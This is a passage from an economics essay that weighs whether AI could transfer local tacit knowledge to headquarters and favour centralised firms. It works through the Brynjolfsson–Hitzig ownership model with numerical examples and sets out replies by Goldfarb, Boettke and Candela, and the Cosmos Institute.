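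Kiesling replies that Acemoglu has misread Hayek. She sees the obstacle as cognitive, because people cannot enter one another's minds, and faster computers do not change that. This is true, but a central system may not need to enter anyone's mind. A model trained on the purchasing manager's recorded calls might predict late deliveries as well as the manager does without having her experience of the calls.

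### When a manager should own her café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine the complexity problem with a mathematical model of a firm that has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, for example in learning what people in a neighbourhood like to eat. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can foresee everything it will involve. Finally, they divide the income according to what each contributes.

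Suppose a manager spends another hour learning about local tastes. Her reward is

⅓ × (what the hour adds when all three cooperate) + ⅙ × (what it adds when she works only with headquarters) + ½ × (what it adds when she works alone)

These fractions come from the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. The managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager has only her own café to work with in the three orders where she joins before headquarters.

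Say the hour adds $120 when all three cooperate, $60 when she works only with headquarters and $12 when she works alone. If she owns her café, her reward is $40 + $10 + $6 = $56.

In the model, her local knowledge and the café are assets that are useless without each other. Suppose only she can hold this knowledge, as Hayek assumed. If headquarters owns the café, she can earn nothing on her own, so her reward falls to $50. If the hour takes $53 worth of effort, she will no longer put it in, although it would have added $120.

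Owning both cafés gives headquarters no extra incentive, because when it works with only one manager, it cannot use the other café without the other manager's knowledge. Central ownership therefore weakens the managers' incentives and leaves those of headquarters unchanged, so the managers should own the cafés. This is Proposition 2, the model's version of Hayek's fifth step.

The result can change if AI makes the manager's knowledge transferable. Headquarters can then own both cafés along with the knowledge needed to run them, and can coordinate the two. Two numbers determine whether this is better:

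- *λ* (lambda) is how many times more an hour of effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only one.
- *α* (alpha) is what the hour adds when the manager works alone, as a share of what it adds when she works with headquarters. Here it is 12/60 = 0.2.

Under central ownership, the manager's reward is now $40 + $10*λ*. She has lost the $6 she got for being able to work alone, but the $10 has grown. Her reward exceeds $56 if *λ* is greater than 1.6. The general condition is

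*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

With *α* at 0.2, coordination has to make her effort more than 60 per cent more productive to give her more reason to learn than if she owned the café. She gets $55 if *λ* is 1.5, which is too little, and $60 if *λ* is 2, which is enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can be better even when *λ* is below the threshold, because headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés.

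Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate *λ* or *α* for any real industry. Two cafés in different towns probably gain little from joint control beyond cheaper coffee beans. An airline may gain a lot from it, because a late aircraft in one city delays passengers and crews in several others.

They also allow for a headquarters that cannot keep up with all its branches. If there are *N* branches and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, the condition becomes

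*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* still at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 of them and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI could therefore strengthen the case for central control by reading faster, even if it captured no tacit knowledge.

### Have firms become more centralised?

The model implies that AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples come from retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies to bake and whether to call in more staff. Walmart began connecting its stores to its head office by satellite in 1987, and managers there came to decide what each store would stock.

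They also cite broader statistics. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. Across American private industry, the share of the four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

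This is reasonable evidence that computers help large firms grow, but weak evidence about AI. Nearly all of it predates widespread use of language models, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue. Concentration also has other causes, such as mergers.

A firm's size also doesn't show who makes its decisions. A chain with 1,000 cafés could let every manager choose her own menu. The Mrs. Fields case does concern decisions, but its shops sold much the same cookies everywhere, so the company may have needed little local knowledge. A chain can centralise decisions by making its branches alike, without learning what their managers know.

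Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose a better test, which is to see whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions away from local managers. Ideally, researchers would also check whether those firms performed as well afterwards. If a chain stopped letting its café managers choose their menus and sales fell, that would suggest the managers still knew something headquarters did not.

### Knowledge can also leave headquarters

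In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to an earlier version of the model, Goldfarb objects that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A franchise company knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while many of a local café's decisions already follow a written manual. If AI made the company's expertise available to anyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain, and might not need the franchise.

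In the model, this would raise *α*. If AI increased what the manager could achieve alone from 20 to 80 per cent of what she achieves with headquarters, the threshold for *λ* would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outward in this way, but they expect central control to remain more attractive where branches depend heavily on one another. Nobody can say how common such cases are without measurements of *λ* and *α*.

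Coordination may not require common ownership either. Goldfarb's examples are Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give small sellers payment systems, logistics and data analysis but leave business decisions to them. But these platforms can collect data from all their sellers, so knowledge may become more centralised even if decisions do not.

Goldfarb's argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI. He notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024, and that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more advanced systems would spread less widely. But access to a model doesn't give people access to a company's files. A café owner may learn from a chatbot how chains generally forecast demand, but the chatbot won't have a particular chain's sales records. Employers can often record their staff, but staff can seldom make employers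 share their data. This imbalance favours headquarters, though it comes from legal and bargaining power rather than the nature of the knowledge.

Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one organisation. This is a serious problem for the broader claim. A café chain can look up the market price of coffee and see what its rivals charge, but an authority that had replaced every market would have no such prices to consult.

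### Knowledge that does not exist until someone tries

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) base their case against AI planning on the contextual problem. They argue that computing cannot replace competition, because some knowledge emerges only when people exchange things they own.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, over the objections of the rest of the company. According to the essay, no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because people came to want it partly because it existed.

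But Morita did have evidence, because he had noticed that people carried large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. An AI system with enough observations might have noticed this too. Neither could have been sure that people would buy the product until somebody sold it. Once Sony did, the sales figures were ordinary data that a model could learn from. The example shows that some questions can be answered only by a trial, but not that a human has to propose the trial or learn from it.

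The essay makes a weaker argument with a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then realises it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not seen the opportunity. The Cosmos Institute concludes that collecting facts is not enough and that such alertness is hard to program. Yet a language model given a list of what was in her kitchen could probably suggest a homemade toy in seconds, though it is much harder to know which of a thousand suggestions people will pay for.

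The need for trials is still a good reason to have many independent decision-makers. Most people at Sony opposed the Walkman, and if a single authority that controlled all production had agreed with them, nobody would have found out that they were wrong. In a market, an entrepreneur can test an unpopular idea and bear the loss if it fails. Even without a central planner, some of the variety in what firms try could disappear if they all relied on the same AI system and received the same advice.

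How much this matters depends on how centralised the imagined economy is. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay points out that its arguments rule out a totally planned economy but not one much more centralised than today's, which is closer to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. Dapprich and Greenwood go further in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, arguing that advances in technology have made socialist planning itself more feasible.

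Nobody has tested whether a modern AI system could hold the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. The closest historical proposal was a computer network that Victor Glushkov urged the Soviet authorities to build in 1962 to help plan the economy. The Cosmos Institute puts its cost at over $1 trillion in today's money. The authorities balked at the expense, so there was no test of whether better computing would have helped.

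### Why people might hide what they know, or stop learning

Hayek wrote that others can use a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or have his "active coöperation". That cooperation may be hard to get from someone who expects to lose from it.

Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* argues that entrepreneurs who expect a government to seize their property may invest less or leave, and that consumers may hoard goods. It says this makes planners' data unreliable, however good their computers are. The article cites research on formerly socialist countries, where prices became informative again only after reforms restored private exchange and budget discipline. This evidence is about governments, which have much more power over people than an employer who records staff to train AI, but employees may have a similar reason to hold back what they know.

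Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out the possibility that people will withhold what they know. In the model, once knowledge is transferable, the three parties agree on who will own it. A real purchasing manager could choose not to record her doubts about a supplier, or give a vague answer when asked how she knew a delivery would be late.

Her employer could pay her to share what she knows. Suppose her skill earns her an extra $10,000 a year, she plans to work for ten more years, and an AI system trained on her calls would end that advantage after two. Sharing her knowledge would cost her $80,000, ignoring interest. If the knowledge were worth $200,000 to the company, a bonus of $120,000 would leave both better off. But Arrow's paradox about selling information makes the right bonus hard to set, and she can't be sure of being paid afterwards unless the contract is very clear.

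A bonus for today's experts might not persuade beginners to learn the same skills. If a skill takes $30,000 worth of effort to acquire and raises pay by $10,000 a year, a beginner who expects ten years of higher pay will gain $100,000 and should make the effort. If he expects the company to copy the skill after two years, he will gain only $20,000 and should not. The company would then have no new skill to copy. This problem differs from the loss of apprenticeships because it could arise even if firms were happy to train people.

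In the slides for a talk on their model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn of a "self-reinforcing cycle" of centralisation and reduced human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge. This warning does not follow from the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α*, because when the condition holds, central ownership increases the café manager's reward for learning, from $56 to $60 if *λ* is 2. The cycle requires a further assumption, such as an AI system that learns local tastes so well that her effort no longer adds anything.

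Researchers do not appear to have measured whether employees hide knowledge or learn less when they expect AI to copy their skills. The petition at Meta against recording shows only that employees objected, and many may have been worried about privacy.

A central system could fairly easily collect local knowledge that somebody gains from disclosing. The firm with forty spare motors would tell any system that might find a buyer. Hayek's shipper would rather keep quiet about which steamers have room, but the ships' owners would benefit from making it known. The system would have much more trouble acquiring the purchasing manager's ability to recognise a false promise, because that ability earns her more if nobody else has it.
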